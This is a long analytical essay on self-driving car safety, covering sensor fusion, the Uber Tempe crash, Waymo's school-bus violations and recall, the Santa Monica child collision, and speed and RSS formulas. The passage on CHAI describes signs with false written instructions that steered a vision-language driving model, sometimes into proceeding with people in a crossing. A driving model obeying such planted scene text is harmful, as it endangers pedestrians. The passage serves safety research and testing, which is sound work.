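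A map can help check for things that stay in one place, such as stop signs, but it can't confirm whether a pedestrian is there. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction and the camera finds none, the car can slow down and look again. Maps also go out of date, so a rule that trusts the map over the camera could reject a correct detection of a newly added stop sign. It is safer to let the map add a reason for caution than to let it cancel a hazard that a sensor has detected.

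To use a map, a car must know where it is, and many systems work that out by matching lidar scans to the map. In road tests, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) shifted the estimated position by more than 4.2 metres with all three localisation methods it attacked. That is more than the width of a typical lane, so the car could look for the stop sign in the wrong place. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) presents a follow-up attack that also works in places with many landmarks, where earlier attacks often failed. The paper's defence compares the lidar's estimate of the car's movement with readings from motion sensors inside the car, which the attacker's laser can't reach.

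### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported that the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
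|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

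Each time the pedestrian's classification changed, the software predicted her path without using her earlier positions. She was walking steadily across the road, but the system kept treating her as a new, stationary object. When the label stayed the same long enough for the system to predict movement, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or cyclist usually would.

The software also did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk an explicit goal of crossing the road. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

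The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the human operator was supposed to take over. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. When the delay ended, the system could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. It was designed not to use full braking merely to reduce the force of a crash, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

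Better tracking would have left enough time to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Under those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph. It was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement. Volvo's system avoided the crash in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

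After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when its label changes, accounts for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brakes without the delay. The company also kept Volvo's braking switched on. In Uber's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

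Tesla's FSD relies on cameras, while Waymo combines them with lidar and radar. The best argument for cameras alone is that people already drive by sight on roads designed for it. Every car needs cameras anyway to read signs and traffic lights, and they are cheap enough to put on millions of cars. Additional sensors cost money, can contradict the cameras and give attackers more targets. The conflict between Uber's and Volvo's radars shows that integrating sensors can cause problems, and the spoofing tests show that lidar can be fooled.

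A camera can fail in conditions where another sensor still works, which is the argument for using more kinds of sensor. In Tempe, radar and lidar both detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact, but she became visible in the forward camera recordings only about two seconds before. This comparison probably exaggerates the camera's weakness. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night could see much better than the recording from one of the cameras suggested, and camera software has improved a lot since 2018. But NHTSA's investigation of FSD suggests that darkness, glare and fog are still difficult for cameras.

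Neither side can settle the dispute with crash totals, because the cars differ in their software, their routes and whether a person is supervising. A fairer test would be to run the same car on the same routes with and without lidar and radar, using software retrained for each version, and compare late detections and false braking.

The existing evidence favours giving a driverless car at least one sensor that doesn't depend on visible light. It supports lidar in particular less strongly, because radar made the first detection in Tempe.

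### What to do when the sensors disagree

Suppose each sensor misses 1% of pedestrians, a tenth of those misses have a common cause, and each sensor separately invents one obstacle per 1,000 km. The simplest rules give very different results:

| Rule | Pedestrians missed | Brakings for nothing per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor detects something | 0.11% | 2 |
| Brake only if both do | 1.9% | Almost 0 |

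Under the first rule, a fleet driving 200,000 km a day would brake for nothing 400 times a day. Some of those stops could cause rear-end crashes. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and another vehicle rear-ended the test car in 25 of them. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those 25 followed false braking. Under the second rule, the car brakes for nothing far less often but misses about 17 times as many pedestrians.

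A graded response is better than either rule. When only one sensor detects a person in the road, the car can brake gently while it checks the next few frames. Suppose it is travelling at 50 km/h, needs one second to check and can then brake at 7 m/s². Slowing at 2 m/s² during the check reduces its total stopping distance from 28 metres to 23. If the person turns out to be a reflection, the car has lost only 7 km/h, and the driver behind has had time to react. If the person is already too close for a second of checking, the car should brake hard at once.

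The system also needs to know when a sensor has stopped working properly. If a jammed lidar shows no pedestrian, that isn't evidence that the road is clear. Sato and colleagues point out that the random scatter of points that jamming produces should be easy to recognise. Recovering the scene is harder because, according to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the jammed points contain almost no information about it. The car should ignore the jammed sector, rely on its other sensors and slow to a speed that suits what they can detect.

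If the disagreement continues, the car should pull over where it can and ask a remote operator for help. If it stopped in the lane indefinitely, anyone with a spoofer could block a road, as the false wall did in the Autoware test.

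## Recognising what a scene implies: schools, buses and likely pedestrians

A second sensor can confirm a pedestrian's presence only once part of her is in view. To slow down before then, a car has to treat a school gate, a stopped bus or a rolling ball as a reason to expect people. Standard detector training doesn't teach this. Annotators draw boxes around the people they can see, and training lowers the score of any box that matches none of them. A box placed on the empty road beside a van because children often run out there would count as an error. A detector can therefore score perfectly on a street without predicting what may happen next.

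### Four steps from a ball to the brakes

Suppose a ball rolls into the road from between two parked cars. A careful driver slows down at once. For a self-driving car to do the same, its software has to complete four steps, and it can fail at any of them:

| Step | What the software has to do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the cue | Detect the ball and track it out of the gap | The detector has no class for balls |
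| Infer what it implies | Allow for a child behind the parked cars | The planner just steers around the ball |
| Estimate the chance | Work out how likely the child is | A ball and a plastic bag get the same estimate |
| Change behaviour | Slow down and prepare to brake | Another goal, such as keeping up with traffic, takes priority |

Invented figures show how much a cue can change the estimate. Suppose cars pass this spot 20 million times, and a child runs out on 1,000 of those passes. A ball rolls out ahead of the child on 200 of the 1,000, and on another 2,000 passes a ball rolls out with no child behind it. The chance of a child is then about 1 in 25,000 without a ball and 200 in 2,200, or 9%, with one. A 9% chance easily justifies slowing down, though it may not justify an emergency stop with a lorry close behind.

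A tester should log the result of each step, because failures at different steps need different remedies. More training images of balls won't help if the planner doesn't respond to a detected ball. In Tempe, Uber's software detected the woman but did not assign her a goal of crossing the road, so that failure came at the inference step.

### Ways to supply context

Engineers have several ways to give the planner this kind of information:

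| Source of context | Input | Output to the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Map and clock | Position, time, school calendar | A lower speed, or streets to avoid |
| Pedestrian intention model | A visible person's movement, posture and surroundings | The probability that the person will cross |
| Relation graph | Detected objects and their positions relative to each other | A risk score for the scene |
| Vision-language model | Camera images with a question or instruction | A description of the hazard, or a path |

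A map rule is the simplest option. It works even when every child is hidden, because it doesn't depend on detecting anyone. But it covers only the places and times that someone has entered, so it would miss a school fair on a Saturday. Live data can fill some of the gaps. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that online apps track school buses, and a robotaxi company could use that data to keep its cars away from them.

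A pedestrian intention model estimates whether someone at the kerb is about to cross. *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2021) tested how well such models could predict, from about half a second of video, whether a person would cross one to two seconds later. The researchers' own model was right 87% of the time on PIE, a set of drives in Toronto. On another dataset, JAAD, its accuracy was 85% when the test included many bystanders far from the road. When the test included only people who were crossing or seemed about to, accuracy fell to 58%, and the model ranked them by likelihood of crossing no better than chance. Newer models score higher, but a tester should still check how many bystanders far from the road were included in the test. These models also need a visible person, so they can't help with the child behind the parked cars.

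A relation graph represents each object as a point and links objects with relations such as "near" or "in the same lane". A network then estimates the risk from the pattern of links. Malawade, Yu and colleagues (2021) reported in *Spatio-Temporal Scene-Graph Embedding for Autonomous Vehicle Collision Prediction* that their graph model predicted simulated collisions 39% earlier than the best previous method. An engineer can inspect the relations in the graph, but the graph omits any object the detector misses, such as a ball.

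A vision-language model processes images and text together. It has learned from text and images of a huge range of situations, so it may connect a ball with a child even if no engineer wrote a rule for it. Some of these models only describe hazards for a separate planner, while others drive the car. SimLingo, the driving model in several of the attack studies, is one of the stronger published examples. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes that each contain a difficult situation. The model completed about 67% of them without a violation. This was a strong result for a research model in 2025, but the model still failed about one route in three.

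### Answers from habit and misleading signs

A fluent description of a hazard doesn't prove that the model used the image. Suppose the right answer to "What should the car do?" is "keep going" in 80% of test scenes. A model that always gives this answer scores 80% without using the image.

DriveBench, a benchmark from *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025), tests for this problem with more than 20,000 questions about driving scenes, given with clean images, corrupted images or no image. The 12 models tested often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or on hints in the question, especially when the image was degraded or missing. A model that answers this way is dangerous in fog because its answers still sound confident and sensible when the camera shows almost nothing.

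Hao, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *DriveAction*, which tests whether models choose the right driving action. Removing the images lowered accuracy by an average of only 3.3%, and removing the language input lowered it by 4.1%. The small drop without images shows that a high score on such a test is weak evidence that a model can recognise hazards. It doesn't prove that the models ignore images, since navigation instructions and other text can legitimately narrow down the right action. A better test uses pairs of images that differ in only one detail. The model passes only if its answer changes when a ball is removed from the road and stays the same when something irrelevant, such as a cloud, is removed.

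Models that can read are also vulnerable to misleading text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) found that signs carrying false instructions changed the decisions of a vision-language driving system in 81.8% of trials. The system could choose to proceed even with people in the crossing. These were research systems, and a production car may have other checks. But an ordinary detector would at worst mislabel such a sign, whereas a model trained to follow language may treat its words as a command. As with maps, a car should use text in the scene only as a reason for more caution.

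Genuine signs can be hard to interpret too. As Koopman notes, a stop sign on a school bus or in a crossing guard's hand means something different from one on a post. After stopping at an ordinary stop sign, a driver can go when the way is clear, but a driver who has stopped for a school bus has to stay stopped.

### Waymo's recall over school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has pulled up with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi with no human operator on board approached such a bus in Atlanta from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove down its left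 side. It passed close to children getting off, and it passed both the stop arm and the arm at the front that keeps children clear of the bumper.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a feature to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. It had caused no known problems of this kind until a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on to clear the road.

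According to this explanation, the cars detected the bus and began to respond correctly, but the software then wrongly ranked another reasonable concern, not holding up the bus, above staying still. The fix gave priority to staying still while the bus's lights flash or its arm is out. Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It reported no collisions.

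According to NHTSA's recall report, the December recall was the formal filing for the November update, which Waymo had already installed. Some coverage treats the update and the recall as two attempts at a fix, and Koopman also counts two failed fixes.

In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD) counted 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo refused the district's demand that it stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. This time-of-day rule would have been very blunt, but it wouldn't have required the car to recognise a bus.

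Five of the 19 passes came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because installation took until 17 November and some of the cars may not have had it yet. Later incidents are stronger evidence. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district lent Waymo seven buses in early December for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. More violations followed. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes one on 19 December, when a Waymo car slowed but didn't fully stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it.

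### A wrong answer from remote assistance

The best-documented incident happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A bus had stopped to pick up students on a road with two lanes in each direction and no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

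An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which people advise driverless cars from a distance. Another car drove past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The car behind it followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

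The software had enough information to stop and send the agent the relevant question, but it then acted on the agent's wrong answer. The NTSB has not determined why the agent answered "No". Possible reasons include a poor video feed, a confusing screen, time pressure and carelessness. The NTSB also hasn't determined whether the software sent the question because it had low confidence in its classification of the signals or because it sends the question at every bus.

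A hypothetical example shows why one answer from an agent shouldn't be enough. Suppose the car estimates a 95% chance that the school bus's signals are active, and agents answer wrongly 2% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, the signals are active in 950, and the agent wrongly says no in 19 of them. The signals are inactive in the other 50, and the agent correctly says no in 49. So 19 of the 68 "no" answers are wrong, and a car that drives on after a "no" would pass an active school bus 28% of the time.

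A wrong "no" is also much more serious, because it can send the car past children, whereas a wrong "yes" only makes it wait unnecessarily. Waymo could let one agent keep a car stopped but require stronger evidence to release it, such as a second agent's agreement or several seconds of video with the stop arm folded. More than a month before this incident, NHTSA had asked the company in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to explain the role of remote assistance and the criteria for passing a stopped bus.

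### Why the counts differ

Published counts differ mostly because of their dates. Austin's school district had counted 19 violations by 20 November and 20 by 1 December. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which makes 24. The NTSB also mentions a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route, which may not be in that total. For Atlanta, CBS News reported six cases in early December, and Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported nine by late January. Blad's figure for Austin is 23, one lower than the district's mid-January count.

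Waymo's recall report lists 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. The district's total is higher, but the two figures don't conflict, because Waymo counted only the citations it linked to one particular defect. Some of the other violations may therefore have had a different cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Reuters still gave the old counts of 19 for Austin and six for Atlanta. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School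 Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA's total is confidential and that its summary lists only eight citations from Austin.

The word "most" suggests that the public counts are incomplete. Austin knew of 16 violations by 18 November. If NHTSA counted all of them, it must have found more than 16 after the fix, but Austin's public tally can include only about eight. NHTSA either has incidents from elsewhere, perhaps including Waymo's own records, or left out some of the early ones.

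The fix probably helped, even though most of the violations came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the fix could have been much longer. In Austin, the rate fell from about 1.5 violations a week before the district's letter to about 0.6 a week over the next eight weeks, though those weeks included the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays.

Waymo's claim about citations can still be true if the later incidents happened before March or went uncited. All 519 of Austin's school buses have cameras that record passing cars, so several months without a citation there would be encouraging. But Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on someone catching the violation as it happens, and schools close for the summer. Violations can also go uncited, as happened with the first incident that Waymo traced to the defect, on 22 September.

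Comparisons with human drivers are no clearer. Waymo's safety chief said that the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025). Koopman roughly estimates that the cars were perhaps ten times worse. An Austin police official said that about 98% of drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, but one driver meets far fewer buses than a fleet does. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

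### Perception, rule, behaviour or remote advice

Several different failures can end with a car passing a school bus:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Evidence from these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The system doesn't detect the bus, lights or stop arm | Austin's transport director said some cars didn't stop at all, but the cause is unknown |
| Rule | The system stops, then goes, as at an ordinary stop sign | He said the cars treated buses this way, but had only their behaviour to go on |
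| Behaviour | The system applies the right rule, then lets another goal override it | Waymo's explanation for the recall |
| Remote advice | A person gives a wrong answer and the car acts on it | The incident of 12 January |

The car's logs can distinguish these causes, but bus camera footage can't, because it shows the car stopping and then driving on whether the car has the wrong rule or a competing goal. NHTSA asked Waymo for video synchronised with the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users, which should show what changed just before the car moved. Waymo and the school district also collected data on light patterns and conditions, so perception may have contributed to some incidents.

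A later recall involved another hazard that cars detected but didn't respond to safely, so a better detector alone would not have solved the problem. On faster roads, Waymo's cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they might not be able to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### Hand-written rules or learned context

Engineers can write the school-bus rule in one sentence: if the red lights are flashing or the stop arm is out, stay stopped. The main advantage of such a short rule is that they can test it almost completely. Suppose the lights can be off, amber or red, the arm can be in, moving or out, the car can approach from four directions, and the remote agent can answer yes, answer no or not respond. Engineers can simulate all 108 combinations. They can also check that no other feature can override the rule.

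But a rule covers only what its author thought of, and nobody can list every sign that a child may be near, such as a ball, an ice-cream van or a dropped scooter. The rule also does nothing if the detector doesn't recognise the bus. And as the recall shows, a sensible rule can cause harm when combined with another sensible rule.

Learned context can cover far more situations, including some that no engineer anticipated, but it is much harder to check. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than one hazard in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent scenes without a miss, and the result applies only to similar scenes. DriveBench shows that a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason, and a misleading sign can cause a model that reads text to make mistakes.

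Koopman suggests that end-to-end learning is likely to struggle with rare situations that have unusual rules, such as school buses. This is plausible, but he doesn't claim that it caused these incidents. Waymo describes a more mixed cause, in which a change in the prediction of other road users triggered a feature that engineers had deliberately added. Both parts might have looked fine when tested separately.

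Rules should govern the car's behaviour in the few situations where the law is clear and a mistake could be fatal. Learned context should be able to make the car more cautious, but not let it ignore those rules. The car will sometimes wait unnecessarily, for instance behind a parked bus with a broken stop arm, so it also needs a carefully checked way to move on. Engineers should rerun all 108 school-bus tests after every update, even one that seems unrelated to buses.

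## Choosing a speed for people who cannot be seen yet

A car that recognises a school street at drop-off time still has to choose a speed. It can't brake for a child who is hidden, so it must already be going slowly enough to stop in time when she appears. How slowly depends on how far the car travels before it stops and how soon she could be in front of it.

### Stopping distance

A car covers some ground before its brakes act and some more while it slows down:

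stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the rate of braking. The car travels a distance of v × t at full speed during the reaction time. It then takes v ÷ a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v ÷ 2, so it travels another v² ÷ (2a) while braking.

With hard braking of 7 m/s² on a dry road and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car needs 5.2 metres to stop from 15 mph and 16.9 metres from 30 mph. Doubling the speed more than triples the distance because the braking part grows with the square of the speed. For the same reason, braking over a given short distance removes less speed from a faster car. A car starting from 30 mph is still doing 24 mph at the point where one starting from 20 mph would have stopped.

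### The highest safe speed past a parked van

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van and needs T seconds from becoming visible to entering the car's path. At a steady speed, the car covers v × T metres in that time. If her crossing point is closer than that, the front of the car gets there before she does, and the car can carry on. If it is further away, the car has to stop. The hardest case is a crossing point exactly v × T metres ahead, so the car can deal with every distance if:

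v × t + v² ÷ (2a) ≤ v × T

Dividing both sides by v and rearranging gives the highest safe speed:

v = 2a(T − t)

T is the side gap between the van and the car's path, divided by the child's running speed. At 3 m/s, a child crosses a gap of 1.5 metres in 0.5 seconds. With the same braking and reaction time as before, the limit is 2 × 7 × 0.2, or 2.8 m/s, which is about 6 mph. The table gives the limit for other gaps, for a slower reaction, and for a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s².

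| Side gap | Dry road, 0.3 s reaction | Dry road, 0.6 s reaction | Wet road, 0.3 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 6 mph | No safe speed | 4 mph |
| 2.0 m | 11 mph | 2 mph | 7 mph |
| 2.5 m | 17 mph | 7 mph | 10 mph |
| 3.5 m | 27 mph | 18 mph | 16 mph |

Widening the gap to the van from 1.5 to 2 metres nearly doubles the limit on a dry road. Where the lane is wide enough, steering away from parked vehicles is therefore an easy alternative to slowing down.

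These limits assume that the child runs straight across at a constant speed, that the system can detect her as soon as she clears the van, and that the brakes reach full force at the end of the reaction time. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds is optimistic. If a tracker needs four detections in a row and the camera takes ten frames a second, the fourth detection comes 0.3 seconds after the first, which leaves no time for the brakes to build up pressure. Detectors also miss children more often than adults, which delays the response further.

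The formula also assumes that the car keeps going when it can get past in time. If it brakes instead, it may arrive at the child's crossing point just as she does, though at a lower speed. To rule this out, a car that always brakes must stop within T seconds, which halves the speed limit to a(T − t). For the 2.5-metre gap, that is about 8 mph instead of 17. Under either limit, the child could still run into the side of the car.

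### The collision in Santa Monica

The Waymo crash of 23 January 2026 was a case of this kind. The fullest official account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), is preliminary. At about 8:30 a.m., the empty robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one on the kerb side, moved towards its front and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the far kerb with minor injuries. The road was dry and the weather clear.

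The speed limit at that point was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was therefore probably speeding moments before the crash. That is possible, but confirming it would take the car's speed log, because the published figures also fit a car that stayed within both limits. If the car reacted in 0.3 seconds and braked at 7 m/s² from 17 mph to 6 mph, it was about 6 metres past the end of the zone when the girl appeared. It could have gone from 15 to 17 mph in those 6 metres by accelerating at about 1 m/s², which is ordinary for a car that has just turned a corner.

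NHTSA says a double-parked SUV hid the girl, while the NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, describes a queue. Either way, a careful driver had reason to expect children. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* reports that, according to Santa Monica police, she had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. That may matter for legal fault, but children getting out of cars near a school often cross in the wrong place, so a speed policy has to allow for it.

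Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports speeds of about 17 mph before braking and under 6 mph at contact. The NTSB's account confirms the 17 mph but gives no impact speed.

Neither federal agency has published a conclusion from its investigation. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account was still marked preliminary in September 2026. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough, including whether it kept to posted speed limits. Reuters mentioned the NHTSA investigation on 9 November but reported no outcome.

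NHTSA asked Waymo how it maps school zones and determines their speed limits, how its cars detect children and groups of children, and how often each car has driven through a school zone or stopped in one for a passenger. The public copy of Waymo's reply omits the answers.

### How much slower would have been enough

Braking at a constant rate over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. If the Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253. The same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car that started at √253, or about 15.9 mph. On these figures, a car driving at the 15 mph limit of the zone it had just left would have stopped less than half a metre short of her.

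This illustrative calculation uses rounded inputs, and small changes in them shift the threshold. If "about 17" mph was really 16.5, the threshold is 15.4 mph, and at 17.5 it is 16.4 mph. The impact speed was "under" 6 mph, so the car may have braked harder or longer than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. Accounting for the shorter distance a slower car travels during its reaction time would also raise it. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², the threshold is about 16.2 mph.

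A slower car would also have arrived later, and a few tenths of a second might have been enough for the girl to get clear. She came from the car's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width. The choice between 15 and 17 mph can therefore decide whether a car hits someone. This doesn't show that 17 mph was negligent, since nobody could have known in advance that the threshold would lie just below it.

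### The comparison with an attentive human

Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* links this description to NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), a benchmark introduced by Waymo (2022). NIEON is a simulated driver who is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

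The model responds faster when the danger develops more suddenly. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes this relationship as a straight line fitted to human drivers who had their eyes on the road. Waymo can make the benchmark stricter by shifting that line, which is roughly like choosing a quicker percentile of drivers. According to the survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), once the model responds, its braking increases at a constant rate to a maximum.

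Waymo's claim about Santa Monica is plausible. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², starting to brake only about 0.3 seconds later raises the impact speed from 6 to 14 mph, and a computer could easily respond that much sooner than a person. The benefit is large because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph. But Waymo didn't publish the response time or braking it used to calculate the 14 mph figure, so outsiders can't check it.

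A more serious limitation of the comparison, as Waymo's own researchers explain, is that NIEON tests only collision avoidance. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, separates this emergency braking or steering from conflict avoidance, which means staying out of trouble in the first place, for example by keeping to the speed limit or allowing for hidden road users. The simulated human starts with the speed and position that the Waymo had chosen, so in Santa Monica it also arrived at 17 mph.

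With the inputs used above, the girl became visible when the car was about 5.9 metres away. The table shows how fast the car would hit her with a quick driver, who reacts in 0.3 seconds, and a slower one, who takes 0.6. For a car initially travelling at 17 mph, these reaction times reproduce Waymo's two figures.

| Speed when she appears | Impact speed, 0.3 s reaction | Impact speed, 0.6 s reaction |
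|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph |
| 20 mph | 13 mph | 19 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 10 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The quick-reacting driver does better than the slow-reacting one at every speed down to 15 mph. But a slow-reacting driver who passes the queue at 12 mph avoids the collision, while a quick-reacting one at 17 mph doesn't. Comparing two drivers at the same speed shows which one reacts better, but not whether either should have been going that fast. Some human drivers would have been going faster than the Waymo. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that the cars obey speed limits in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster car would have caused a much more severe collision.

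The tests behind the benchmark have the same limitation, because the Waymo and NIEON both began at the Waymo's speed. Scanlon and colleagues simulated 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which the Waymo had to respond to someone else's unexpected action. The Waymo avoided 12 of the collisions, and NIEON avoided 10. The Waymo reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%, and the Waymo's risk was lower in every case. The difference of two collisions is small, but the results are good evidence that the car responds well once a conflict has begun.

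*The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety* (2022) made a similar objection soon after the benchmark appeared. It argued that beating NIEON was promising but only half of what a safe driver needs to do, because a car must also not make avoidable mistakes of its own.

A newer model called ReD, or Reference Driver, may help to fill the gap. Waymo (2026) developed it with Delft University of Technology and introduced it in June 2026. ReD simulates how a careful driver updates beliefs about other people and chooses between braking and swerving. Waymo says it can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and so avoids the conflict entirely. To apply it to the Santa Monica crash, researchers could start the simulation at the corner and let ReD set the speed past the queue. Waymo's announcement doesn't mention such a test, but the company has released the research code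 under a non-commercial licence, so outside researchers could attempt one. They would also have to check that ReD slows down for hidden people as much as real careful drivers do.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Engineers have several ways to build this kind of caution into a car. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, is a set of formulas for staying out of situations in which a crash is unavoidable. Its best-known formula gives the shortest safe distance behind another car:

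distance = v × t + ½ × p × t² + (v + p × t)² ÷ (2b) − w² ÷ (2c)

The rear car travels at v and the front car at w. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, c. The rear car might still be accelerating at p during its reaction time t, and then brakes at b or harder. If both cars are travelling at 30 mph, with t = 0.5 seconds, p = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and c = 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 22 metres.

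RSS treats hidden road users in a similar way. The car must already be travelling at a speed that lets it respond properly from the moment the person first becomes visible. Since a hidden person could in theory be sprinting, RSS needs an upper limit on the speed she can reasonably be expected to reach. With a side gap of 2 metres, the parked-van formula limits the car to 11 mph if she is assumed to move at 3 m/s, or 22 mph if she is assumed to move at 2 m/s.

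The guarantee that the car won't cause a collision therefore holds only if everyone stays within the assumptions and the car detects what is visible. If a child runs faster than the assumed limit, the car can hit her even though it followed the rules. Testers can learn very little from a company's claim that its car complies with RSS unless the company also publishes the speeds and braking rates it assumed.

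### Reachable sets

A reachable set is every position that a road user could occupy at a given moment. To plan for hidden people, the software marks the parts of the street that its sensors can't see and assumes that a person could be standing anywhere in them with enough room. It then expands those areas at the person's assumed top speed, so at 3 m/s their edges move outwards by 30 cm every tenth of a second. The planner may choose only a path that stays out of the expanding areas and ends in a safe stop, or one that gets past before they reach the lane.

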